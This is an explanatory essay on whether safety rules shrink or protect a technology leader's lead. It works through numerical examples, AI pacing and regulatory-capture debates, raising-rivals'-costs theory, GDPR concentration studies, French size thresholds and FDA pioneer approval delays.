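# Do safety regulations reward laggards and punish leaders in technology races?

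## What the claim says and how a rule can change a lead

In a technology race, several developers work towards the same capability, and each gains by reaching it first. Makers of drugs, medical devices, telephone networks and artificial intelligence (AI) have all run such races under regulation. A safety rule may require a developer to test its product, document it, wait for a permit or hold back a feature, all of which cost money or take time. A rule that delays one developer more than another changes the gap between them as well as the risk from their products.

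The leader in a race is the developer with the most capable technology at a given moment. A laggard is any other developer still in the race. The lead is the time a laggard needs to reach the leader's present capability. The burden of a rule is the money, time or options a developer gives up because of it.

### Two opposite claims

One claim is that safety rules slow the front-runner while the others catch up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a version of this argument in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. It argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Politicians apply the same reasoning to countries. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds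 it in Washington and, in a narrower form, in Beijing. Under the doctrine, a state should put off oversight until it has won the race, because each month gained adds more to its security than oversight would add by reducing risk.

The rival claim is that safety rules protect the leader by keeping newcomers out. It came up again in December 2026, when VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", the term for an industry's takeover of the body that should police it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want rules to "block new competitors". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,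 points out that the company asking for a slowdown is currently winning. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). The case shows how far regulation can protect established companies. But the Board decided directly which airlines could fly which routes, and a rule requiring companies to test their products does not include that power. A leader's request for regulation also does not settle whether the rule would protect it from competition. A company would ask for a rule that shut out its rivals, but it would also ask for one if it feared the technology and would lose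 ground by slowing down alone.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that safety rules punish leaders needs four things to be true:

1. The rule costs developers time or money.
2. It costs the leader more than it costs the laggard.
3. The difference is large relative to the lead.
4. A smaller lead lowers the reward for leading, or for complying with the rule.

The rival claim agrees that rules are costly but holds that they burden the laggard more than the leader. Most of the evidence from older industries concerns this disagreement. It covers compliance costs in firms of different sizes, approval times for first and later entrants in drugs and devices, and telecom rules that single out the dominant firm. The telecom evidence also bears on the reward for leading, because researchers can observe whether the dominant firm keeps investing. Formal models of races address how large a difference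 in burden has to be before it matters, and how it affects the incentive to take precautions. In AI, the dispute over legal thresholds is also about who bears the larger burden, while proposals to slow development, such as a waiting period before a new model may be used to help build the next, would increase the burden itself. The enforcement record bears on whether developers comply at all.

### A six-month lead

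Suppose the leader finishes a model six months before the laggard finishes an equally capable one. A rule bars every developer from using a new model, for customers or for its own research, until the model passes a safety review. The leader's review takes four months. The table counts months from the day the leader finishes its model.

| Laggard's review | Leader may use its model | Laggard may use its equal | Lead |
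|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, like the leader's | month 4 | month 10 | 6 months |
| 2 months, because it learns from the leader's case | month 4 | month 8 | 4 months |
| None, because it is exempt | month 4 | month 6 | 2 months |
| 6 months, for want of compliance staff | month 4 | month 12 | 8 months |

The new lead equals the old lead, plus the laggard's delay, minus the leader's delay. The leader waits four months in every row, so whether its lead shrinks or grows depends on how long the laggard waits. When both reviews take four months, the leader loses four months of sales but keeps the same lead.

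Both claims can hold for the same rule, because they tend to concern different rivals. A company six months behind the leader, with its own lawyers, may learn from the leader's case and cut the gap to four months. A start-up that is also six months behind, but has nobody to write the safety documents, may fall eight months behind.

A developer that slows down alone is like a leader whose rival is exempt, because it loses four months and the laggard loses none. Anthropic's warning describes this situation, and so does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, which reports on a petition by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone does better if all hold back, but anyone who holds back alone loses. The petitioners concluded that governments should act, since no single laboratory could. Their reasoning is an objection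 to restraint by one company, not to a rule that delays all companies equally.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) relies on that difference. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced AI capability without stopping it, and Amodei says that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In the example, this corresponds to the case where both reviews take four months. Critics can read the same promise as an admission that pacing keeps the present leader in front, since a rule that leaves every distance unchanged has that effect.

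But a country can delay all its own companies equally without delaying a foreign laggard, and then the lead is again two months. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* adds that some domestic rules would slow foreign developers more than American ones. Limits on publishing AI research, or on sharing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would do this by leaving foreign developers less to copy.

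### What a laggard gains from the leader

The laggard with the two-month review benefits from a spillover, meaning that it gains from the leader's work, including the leader's dealings with the regulator, without paying for it. The leader has to find out which tests the regulator accepts, and the regulator has to find out what to ask. The next applicant benefits from what both have learned.

Something similar may have happened in China. According to Abiri, regulators held back ERNIE-Bot, the search company Baidu's chatbot, for roughly six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the documentation had a standard form. The contrast fits a spillover, but it is weak evidence that Baidu lost ground. Eleven companies had approval less than a month after the rules took effect in August 2023, so several rivals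 were approved at almost the same time as Baidu, and Abiri does not estimate how the delay affected Baidu's position.

Technology spills over too, and this kind of spillover can protect a lead under regulation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The group estimates that if American developers halted, China would need about a year to catch up, because it would have nothing new to copy.

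The estimate changes the result for the exempt laggard in the example. If the ordinary lead is six months and the laggard would need twelve to catch up with the leader standing still, it covers a third of the distance during the leader's four-month review, rather than two thirds. It then needs another four months at its usual speed after the leader's model comes out, so the lead falls to four months instead of two. This calculation assumes that the review keeps the leader's work out of the laggard's reach. If the laggard can steal the model during the review, the protection disappears. AI Futures Project similarly argues that a country that slowed down and used the time to guard its models might end up further ahead than one that raced and lost them to spies.

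Lawfare describes the reverse effect, in which acceleration by the leader "often hastens catch-up by competitors". A leader that speeds up therefore adds less to its lead than the extra progress it makes, just as a leader that slows down loses less of its lead than the progress it gives up.

### Unequal in the text, unequal in the effect

A symmetric rule puts the same duties on every developer, even if some find them harder to meet. An asymmetric rule puts heavier duties on some developers, based on size, market position or capability. Among companies under the same law, only the exemption in the example requires an asymmetric rule. The same symmetric rule, "every new model must pass a safety review", can produce a lead of six, four or eight months, depending on which companies have staff and which have learned from others.

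Astral Codex Ten's 2025 blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with the Colorado AI Act of 2024. The California and New York laws apply to the largest AI developers, who must publish safety policies and test for catastrophic misuse. According to the essay, these duties are cheap for companies of that size. Colorado's law applies to any institution that uses AI to make decisions about people, and requires a yearly impact assessment from schools and small businesses as well as corporations. The essay predicts that this broader law will do more damage, because small organisations may give up on AI and leave some markets to one big company with a good legal team. This is a forecast by an opponent of the Colorado law, but a similar burden fell on small banks, which bore a disproportionate share of the costs of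 complying with the Dodd-Frank Act.

An asymmetric rule needs a way to tell developers apart. For AI, a common candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, so those from the largest training runs tend to be near the frontier, the highest level of AI capability reached so far.

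The match is loose, because better methods make the same capability cheaper every year. Abiri cites an estimate that training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. If duties begin at a fixed level of capability, a laggard comes under them as soon as it matches the leader's model, but if they begin at a fixed amount of compute, it may match that model with less compute and never come under them.

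### Three meanings of "leader"

People who argue about whether rules punish leaders often have different companies in mind. "Leader" can mean the most capable developer, the largest, or the most careful. Imagine three firms. Alder has 400 employees and the most capable model. Birch has 90,000 employees and most of the customers, but its model is six months behind Alder's. Cedar's model is a year behind Alder's because Cedar tests each model for months longer than the others do.

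Birch could easily afford a rule requiring a compliance office of fifty people, but it would be a serious expense for Alder. A rule for whichever company has the most users would apply only to Birch. A rule requiring every company to run the tests Cedar already runs might delay Alder and Birch by four months without delaying Cedar, which would then be eight months behind Alder instead of twelve. This last rule would shrink the most capable developer's lead and reward the most careful developer.

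Anthropic's warning is about careful developers, whereas Sacks and Karpf mean companies that are ahead in capability or sales. The warning about voluntary pauses also extends to law. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *responsible scaling policy v3* quotes the worry that even regulation may be too hard to enforce everywhere, so that responsible actors comply while irresponsible ones rush ahead. A developer that ignores a rule and escapes punishment is in effect exempt from it.

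### How much a lead is worth

Even a rule that costs the leader more may cost too little to change its lead much. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety tests in the American bills would cost about $25 million, while training a future frontier model would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told its author that staff, complexity and delay would bring the figure nearer 1% of training costs, and the essay adds another 1% for later requirements such as outside audits. At 2% in total, a tenfold American advantage over China in compute would shrink to about 9.8 times.

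The essay equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If equal multiples of compute add equal amounts of time to a lead, the loss is three to six days. The essay also says that selling advanced chips to China could cut a projected thirtyfold advantage to 1.7-fold, which by the same conversion would shorten the lead by fifteen to thirty months.

These calculations apply to rules that cost money. A rule that instead made the leader, but not its rival, wait four months would cut a six-month lead by two thirds, even if the paperwork cost little. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that the argument works only in some possible futures, depending partly on how much regulation slows development and how soon China catches up.

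It is harder to estimate how much the leader loses when it loses its lead. Abiri doubts that leads in AI last long enough to justify giving up oversight, because on one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. When a lead is short, a rule has less to destroy, but any given delay also takes away a larger share of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity but the balance of power between countries did not change, which suggests that a lead may be worth a great deal to a company and rather little to its government.

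Part of the reward for leading is influence. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can do more to move others towards safer practice when it is ahead, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On this view, a rule that made a careful leader lose its position would weaken the example it sets.

A rule can reduce the reward for complying even when the leader keeps its lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to find that a model had reached a higher level of capability, since that finding triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A law that relied on developers to report their own capabilities would create the same incentive, which would grow with the difference in burden between leader and laggard. In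 the example, a leader that reports honestly loses four months of its lead if the laggard is exempt, but none if the laggard must pass an equally long review.

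## Compliance costs and the size of the firm

The claim that safety rules protect leaders usually starts from fixed compliance costs, which stay the same however much a firm sells. Suppose a rule requires every developer to buy a $10 million outside audit each year, and two firms each charge $100 a year per customer and keep a tenth of their revenue as profit.

| | Smaller firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
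| Yearly revenue | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Audit as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.2% |
| Customers | 500,000 | 50 million |
| Audit cost per customer | $20 | $0.20 |
| Profit before the audit | $5 million | $500 million |
| Result after the audit | loss of $5 million | profit of $490 million |

Both firms pay the same amount for the audit, but the smaller firm pays a hundred times as much per customer. This cost can also slow the smaller firm down. If each firm spends half its revenue on research and pays for the audit out of that budget, the audit takes 40% of the smaller firm's research budget and 0.4% of the larger firm's.

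Costs that grow with the business do not have this effect. If a rule requires a human to check one in every thousand transactions, both firms pay roughly the same share of revenue. Revenue can also be a poor guide to what a young firm can afford. A start-up with $50 million in sales and $2 billion from investors can easily pay for the audit.

### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

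The table shows why a small firm might oppose the audit, but not why the large firm would support it, since the audit costs the large firm $10 million too. Salop and Scheffman (1983) gave a reason in *Raising Rivals' Costs*: a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs by a sufficiently larger amount.

Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small competitors. Each small firm produces until one more unit would cost it as much as the price, and the dominant firm serves the remaining customers. When a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing each extra unit, they produce less at any given price. That leaves more customers for the dominant firm, which can charge more without losing sales. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

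The size of the price rise, with the dominant firm's output held constant, follows from the model:

price rise = increase in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f)]

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which total market sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The dominant firm's market share is s, and f is the percentage by which the small firms expand output when the price rises by 1%.

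Suppose a dominant firm has 60% of the market, the small firms' elasticity of supply, f, is 2, and a rule adds $10 to their marginal cost. If customers have few alternatives and the elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, the price rises by about $6.15, and the dominant firm profits from the rule as long as its own cost per unit rises by less than that. If customers leave more readily and e is 2, the price rises by about $2.86. If they would all leave at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and the dominant firm can only lose.

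A firm can benefit from raising its rivals' costs even if they stay in business, and without selling at a loss for years as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman list product standards and other government regulation among the ways to do this. They write that a mandatory standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator". They also cite a reading of a US mining case in which an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for large, mechanised ones.

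A flat audit fee fits this model badly, because it leaves the cost of one more unit unchanged. A small firm that pays the $10 million and stays in business has no reason to produce less. The dominant firm benefits only if the fee drives some rivals out of business or keeps new ones from starting. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional theory focused on variable costs, so it does not directly cover the fixed costs people usually have in mind when they complain about compliance.

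In the example, suppose the audit closes the smaller firm and all its customers move to the larger one. They bring in $5 million at $10 of profit each, which is half the price of the audit. The larger firm breaks even if it can also charge each customer ten cents more a year, which it may well be able to do with less competition. A large firm can therefore gain from a fixed cost, but the gain depends on how many rivals close and how prices change afterwards.

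### What a leader's support for a rule can prove

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often infer that a rule protects the leader because the leader supports it. Under Salop and Scheffman's conditions, this inference fails if customers can easily switch to other products or to suppliers beyond the reach of the law, because the leader then cannot recover its compliance costs through a higher price. Its support must have another motive, such as fear of the technology, discussed earlier.

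The rule may also be profitable for the laggards. Salop and Scheffman show that when barriers keep newcomers out, a measure that raises every firm's costs equally can raise profits across the industry. This happens if marginal costs rise by more than average costs and customers keep buying, because the price they pay then rises by more than the average cost. In that case, the leader gains no ground on its established competitors.

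Some rules also increase demand. If people trust an audited product more, they may buy more of it, and both the leader and the laggard can benefit. To show that a rule protects the leader, a critic would need to know what it costs the leader, what it costs the rivals and how much demand would fall if prices rose, which a public statement of support does not reveal.

### Web technology companies under the GDPR

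The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let researchers observe how nearly the same duties affect large and small firms. Since 25 May 2018, firms that process the personal data of people in the EU have needed a legal basis, such as consent, and have had to limit what they collect. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a firm with revenue of €50 million can be fined up to 40% of it, compared with 4% for a firm with €5 billion.

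Most websites rely on outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular sites. They loaded each homepage 14 times between 23 May and 3 December 2018, simulating a visit from France, and recorded which vendors' servers the page contacted. One week after the law took effect, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

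The cuts were uneven. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. They defined a vendor's market share as its share of all links between websites and vendors.

| Type of vendor | Index just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
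|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

Concentration rose by 17% overall in the first week and by 25% in advertising. By the end of the year, overall concentration had returned to its original level, while advertising remained about 6% more concentrated.

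Google and Facebook account for the increase. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's in 98.9% of cases. With the two companies excluded, the index fell by 6.2%. Fixed compliance costs alone don't easily explain this, because if larger vendors simply paid less per customer to comply, the larger of the remaining vendors should also have gained on the smaller ones.

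The websites' legal risk is a better explanation. Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so it has a reason to choose vendors it expects to comply. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably handled personal data and by less than 6% among the others. Consent pop-ups made little difference, since the index rose by 25 points both on sites that used a known privacy tool and on sites that did not. A large firm can therefore gain from a safety rule because customers consider it the safer choice, even if its compliance costs are no lower than its rivals'.

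Google and Facebook still lost customers, but they gained market share because their competitors lost more. Google's visitor-counting service fell from 78% of the sites to 72%, and Facebook fell from 50% to 45%. A company that loses customers under a law might well oppose it even if the law strengthens the company against its rivals, so a leader's opposition is as hard to interpret as its support.

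The use of vendors fell within days of the deadline, which is strong evidence that the GDPR caused the decline. Changes over the rest of the year are harder to attribute to the law, because Johnson and colleagues had only one measurement from before it and no comparison group that it didn't affect. The use of vendors had been growing for years, which may explain part of the rebound. Weak enforcement may also explain part of it, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020.

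### Later studies of the same law

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) studied more than 110,000 sites for twelve months before the GDPR and six months after. They found a far smaller effect in the same direction. Counting all of Google's services as one firm, they estimated that the index rose by 16 points from 951, or 1.7%. Google's overall market share grew by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. It rose by 1.4 points in visitor analytics and fell by 1.1 points in video players.

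Much of the gap between the two results probably comes from where the researchers collected their data. Peukert and colleagues used records from computers in California, so they mostly saw how sites treated American visitors, for whom many sites had no duty to change anything. They also averaged over six months, whereas the 17% describes a single week. Their sample included more of the less popular sites, which cut their vendors more than the most visited ones did. Peukert and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the law burdened smaller organisations more, but those sites may have had less use for the vendors they dropped.

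The most direct challenge came from Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*. They compared 294 publishers inside and outside the EU from May 2017 to December 2019. The average number of trackers (vendors' software that collects data about visitors) per publisher rose from 16.6 to 22.8 in the EU and from 9.3 to 19.4 elsewhere. If EU publishers had added as many as the others, they would have averaged about 26.7, so the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of four trackers per publisher, or 15%. Providers with a high market share accounted for more than half of the reduction, and trackers from small providers did not decline significantly. Miller and colleagues conclude that the GDPR did not increase concentration.

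Their comparison group improves on the earlier work, but their conclusion goes further than the data support. They divided providers into a large and a small group and counted the trackers in each, so Google could have gained on every other company in the large group without changing the counts. The estimate also assumes that EU publishers, which started with many more trackers, would have added ten more each without the law. In a wider sample of 29,735 publishers, the reduction shrinks to about one tracker.

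*Before and after GDPR* (2021) found little change in either direction for mobile apps, with the same handful of tracking companies remaining prominent on the UK version of Google's app store. *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, still says only that the law "may have inadvertently increased market concentration". There is good evidence that the two biggest companies gained briefly, and for longer in advertising, but not that large vendors in general gained a permanent advantage.

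### Exemptions for small firms

Legislators who worry about small firms usually exempt them. Most countries spare smaller businesses some of the regulations or taxes that larger ones face, as Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen note in *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (2017). An exemption turns a symmetric rule into an asymmetric one. In the example, it removes the smaller firm's compliance cost of $20 per customer. It also sets a size threshold, and a firm that grows past it loses the exemption.

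A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, form a health and safety committee, accept a union representative and send the labour ministry detailed information about its staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano and colleagues, 2016) examined French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that far more of them had 49 employees than 50, a bulge that did not appear among American firms.

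Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the duties from the distribution of firm sizes. Without a threshold, the number of firms declines smoothly as size increases, following a power law. In France, the curve has a hump just below 50 employees and a dip just above, and it continues at a lower level for larger firms. The hump shows how many firms stayed small to avoid the duties, and the lower level shows how much smaller the regulated firms remained. Together they imply that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

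A firm with 49 employees who cost €40,000 a year each would pay another €40,000 for a fiftieth, but hiring that person would also bring the whole workforce under the rules. This adds 2.3% of the €2 million payroll, or €46,000 a year, so the new employee would have to bring in more than €86,000 a year to be worth hiring. Many firms would turn down the extra business or find another way to do it.

Nearly all of this cost grew with the number of employees, so above the threshold, a firm with 5,000 employees had no great advantage over one with 500. Complying with a rule does not always get cheaper with size, and anyone who claims that it does for a particular rule has to show that the costs are fixed.

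Small, exempt firms avoided the burden and also benefited from cheaper labour, because regulated firms hired fewer people, which pushed wages down. If wages could adjust freely, small firms' profits would rise by about 7%, while total wages and large firms' profits would each fall by more than 1%. French wages do not fall easily, so Garicano and colleagues estimate that much of the adjustment came through unemployment and that the rules cost 3.4% of national output. These estimates do not include what workers gained from safety committees and representation.

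Some of the bulge may reflect misreporting. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* raises the possibility that firms near a threshold declare fewer employees than they have. Such firms would have kept growing while escaping the duties, so the rules would do less damage to growth than the bulge suggests, but would also protect workers less. Garicano and colleagues allowed for evasion in a separate test, and their results held up.

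### Innovation near the line

For a technology race, it matters more whether the 50-employee threshold discourages new ideas. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied this using patents from French firms. Khodr, in *Regulation and Innovation*, puts the sample at 182,347 firms. The share of firms that patented dropped sharply just below 50 employees.

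Firms of that size might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so Aghion and colleagues added a stronger test. They looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their existing export markets, a change the firms could hardly have caused. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold, which had a reason not to grow, responded much less.

Using a model fitted to these patterns, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the French rules reduce innovation in the whole economy by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms with 50 or more employees, which innovate less because the rules cost them more as they grow. Phasing in the duties as firms grow would remove the reason to stop at 49 employees, but it would recover only part of the loss.

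The rules deterred small improvements, but Aghion and colleagues found no negative effect on major inventions. They identified these by how often later patents cited them and how new the wording of their own patents was. The earlier example suggests why the effect differed. The duties cost about €16,000 for each person added if an invention lets the firm grow from 49 employees to 52, but about €1,200 if it lets the firm grow to 200, so the bigger invention is still worth pursuing.

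Some AI laws use revenue thresholds to spare small developers, which gives a company just below the threshold a similar reason to hold back. But like the French firms with a major invention, a developer that expects its next model to multiply its sales should be less affected by the threshold than a company selling modest improvements.

None of these studies observed a race. Market shares on the web show which vendors had the most customers, but a vendor can gain customers without changing how long its rivals need to match its technology. A fixed cost that protects a large leader would work against a small leader, such as Alder in the earlier example of three AI firms. The French data record employees and patents but not a firm's technological position, so a firm that stopped at 49 employees could have been first or last in its field.

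## First and later entrants in drug and device approval

Approval records for medical products come closer to showing a race, because they show the order in which firms applied to sell similar products and how many months each waited. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve every new drug and high-risk medical device before its maker can sell it. The first firm to apply with a given kind of product is the pioneer, and later applicants are follow-on entrants. The pioneer is usually the leader when it applies, but a follow-on entrant may take the lead with a better product.

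### The first device of its kind

High-risk devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, go through premarket approval, in which the maker submits clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined 847 such devices that firms submitted between 1977 and 2007 and the FDA later approved. The devices covered 249 product codes, which are narrow categories the FDA assigns by design and function. Stern defined the pioneer as the first applicant in a code and the first follow-on entrant as the first firm to apply after the FDA had approved the pioneer's device.

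Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than first follow-on entrants. The estimate adjusts for firm, medical specialty, year, expedited review and the firm's number of earlier approvals. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), gives the same figures.

The delay fell mainly on the pioneer. When Stern compared all the applicants in each code, the first took 5.7 months longer than the baseline and the second only 0.2 months longer. Some of those second applicants may have filed while the FDA was still reviewing the pioneer's device, so even a close rival seems to avoid most of the delay.

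Pioneers were the only approved seller for an average of 3.8 years, or 2.8 years for cardiovascular devices. If the FDA had reviewed them as quickly as the first follow-on entrant and nothing else had changed, they would have been alone on the market for about 4.4 and 3.4 years. The extra delay shortened that period by 14% to 18%.

Stern also estimated that a 7.2-month delay costs about $6.7 million, or 7% of the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market, which is about $94 million. The estimate assumes that the whole sum is tied up during the delay and that investors expect a return of 11.5% a year.

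Stern's estimate that the delay costs 8% of a device's lifetime revenue is less reliable. It relies on the annual report of Medtronic, the largest device company, which earned 38% of its 2013 revenue from products introduced in the previous three years. Stern assumes that a typical device earns the same share of its lifetime revenue in its first three years. A delay of 7.2 months is a fifth of that period, and a fifth of 38% is about 8%. But the share of a company's revenue that comes from new products does not show when a single product earns its revenue, and a delay may postpone some sales without eliminating them.

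A long wait is hardest on a firm that cannot easily raise money. Among makers of cardiovascular devices, Stern classed a firm as financially constrained if it was privately held, had less than $500 million in yearly revenue and did not belong to a larger company. Depending on how Stern treated later takeovers, such firms made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of follow-on entrants. The gap suggests that the delay discourages small firms from going first, much as a fixed compliance cost would. But the evidence is thin, since none of the three versions of the comparison is statistically significant at the 5% level. Small firms may also go first less often because they have less to spend on research.

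Stern's records leave out devices that never reached approval. The FDA almost never rejects a high-risk device at the end of its review, but makers probably abandon more of them before that point. If follow-on firms give up on difficult reviews more readily than pioneers, the follow-on firms that remain will look unusually fast, and the estimate will overstate the pioneer's disadvantage. The records also begin on the day of the application, so they leave out any difference in the time spent on earlier clinical trials.

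### Unfamiliar technology or unpublished criteria

The FDA could take longer to review a pioneer's application because its reviewers do not understand the technology, or because nobody has yet settled what the application should contain. Acorn Cardiovascular had the second problem with a device for shrinking enlarged hearts. The company thought it was close to approval in 2002, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

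To separate the two explanations, Stern used the fact that a new product code does not always mean a new technology. In 1984 the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses. From 1997 it gave separate codes to some later designs, such as those with two electrodes in the heart. The first device in each of these codes counted as a pioneer, although reviewers had known the technology for more than a decade.

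Stern grouped cardiovascular devices into eight broad functions, such as stents and heart valves, and compared the effects of being first in a product code and being first to perform a function. The first device in a code still took 7.2 months longer. Being first to perform a function had no detectable effect, but with only eight functions the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% margin of error from about 13 months faster to 9 months slower. The results show that pioneers face a delay even when the technology is familiar, but do not rule out a further delay for unfamiliar technology.

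Stern then looked at what happened when the FDA published guidance, which sets out what an application for a particular device should contain and how the agency will judge it. The table gives average approval times in months for four groups of devices.

| Device | Guidance published | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
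| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 |

Only 15 of the 64 devices came after the guidance, and the FDA may have chosen device types that were about to become easier to review anyway. Stern therefore matched each device with similar ones whose type never received guidance. In that comparison, guidance cut approval times by 6.1 months, or 41%.

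This makes published criteria a promising remedy for the pioneer's delay, but criteria that a regulator writes after seeing the first few cases speed up only later firms. Five makers of drug-eluting stents (tubes that hold an artery open and release medication) had applied, and four had won approval, before the guidance appeared. Pre-release tests of AI models would have the same problem if regulators worked out the criteria while testing the leader's product.

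A regulator can help a pioneer earlier by advising it during its trials. Under the FDA's breakthrough therapy programme, senior staff do this for drugs whose early results suggest a substantial improvement on existing treatments. According to *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF, the programme shortened late-stage clinical development by 23%. The FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* is open to devices that treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively. Both programmes select products for their medical promise, so they do not help a pioneer whose device is new but only modestly useful.

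### Faster approval for the first drug

Order of entry has the opposite effect for drugs. Stern ran the same analysis on 693 new drugs from the same period, dividing them into disease groups such as statins or contraceptives.

| | New drugs | High-risk devices |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval time | 23.5 months | 18.1 months |
| Average for the first in its group | 19.3 months | 21.5 months |
| Change with each later place in the order | 2% longer | 1% shorter |
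| Share with expedited review | 44% | 10% |

In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) predicted an advantage for early drugs using a model of a regulator that treats all firms alike. In the model, the regulator worries about its reputation for safety, which it could not repair by withdrawing a bad drug early. It therefore waits for evidence until the benefit of approving the drug exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting longer.

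In the model, the harm that the regulator has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true rate of harm, σ is the amount of noise in the trials and z(t) is a random term with variance t. An estimate of μ from these observations alone has a standard error of σ ÷ √t, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as long.

In Carpenter's model, firms the regulator already knows have an advantage. Suppose σ is 12 and the regulator wants to reduce its uncertainty to 3. This takes 16 months for an unknown firm. If the regulator's experience with a familiar firm is equivalent to six months of evidence, it needs only ten more. Up to a point, familiarity helps even a firm with a slightly below-average safety record, because the regulator has less left to learn about it.

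Early entrants gain instead from pressure by patients, who press hard for approval when they have no treatment and less hard once they have one. The regulator then has less reason to hurry, even if the next drug is better. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, give the example of AIDS. Public pressure waned after the FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in 1987, and several later drugs took longer to approve although they were arguably better.

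Carpenter and several co-authors tested the prediction in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), using 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006. Later entrants waited 3.6 months longer for each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of entry order. The pattern depended on characteristics of the disease and hardly at all on those of the firm, which supports patient pressure over regulatory capture as the explanation.

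The first drug's advantage over the next rival is small. Stern cites the 2010 results as showing that the second drug took just over a week longer. At Stern's rate of 2% per place, a tenth drug would take about 20% longer than the first, adding nearly four months to 19.3 months. The difference is probably smaller today because reviews are faster. The median FDA drug review took 9.6 months in a 2026 study summarised by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

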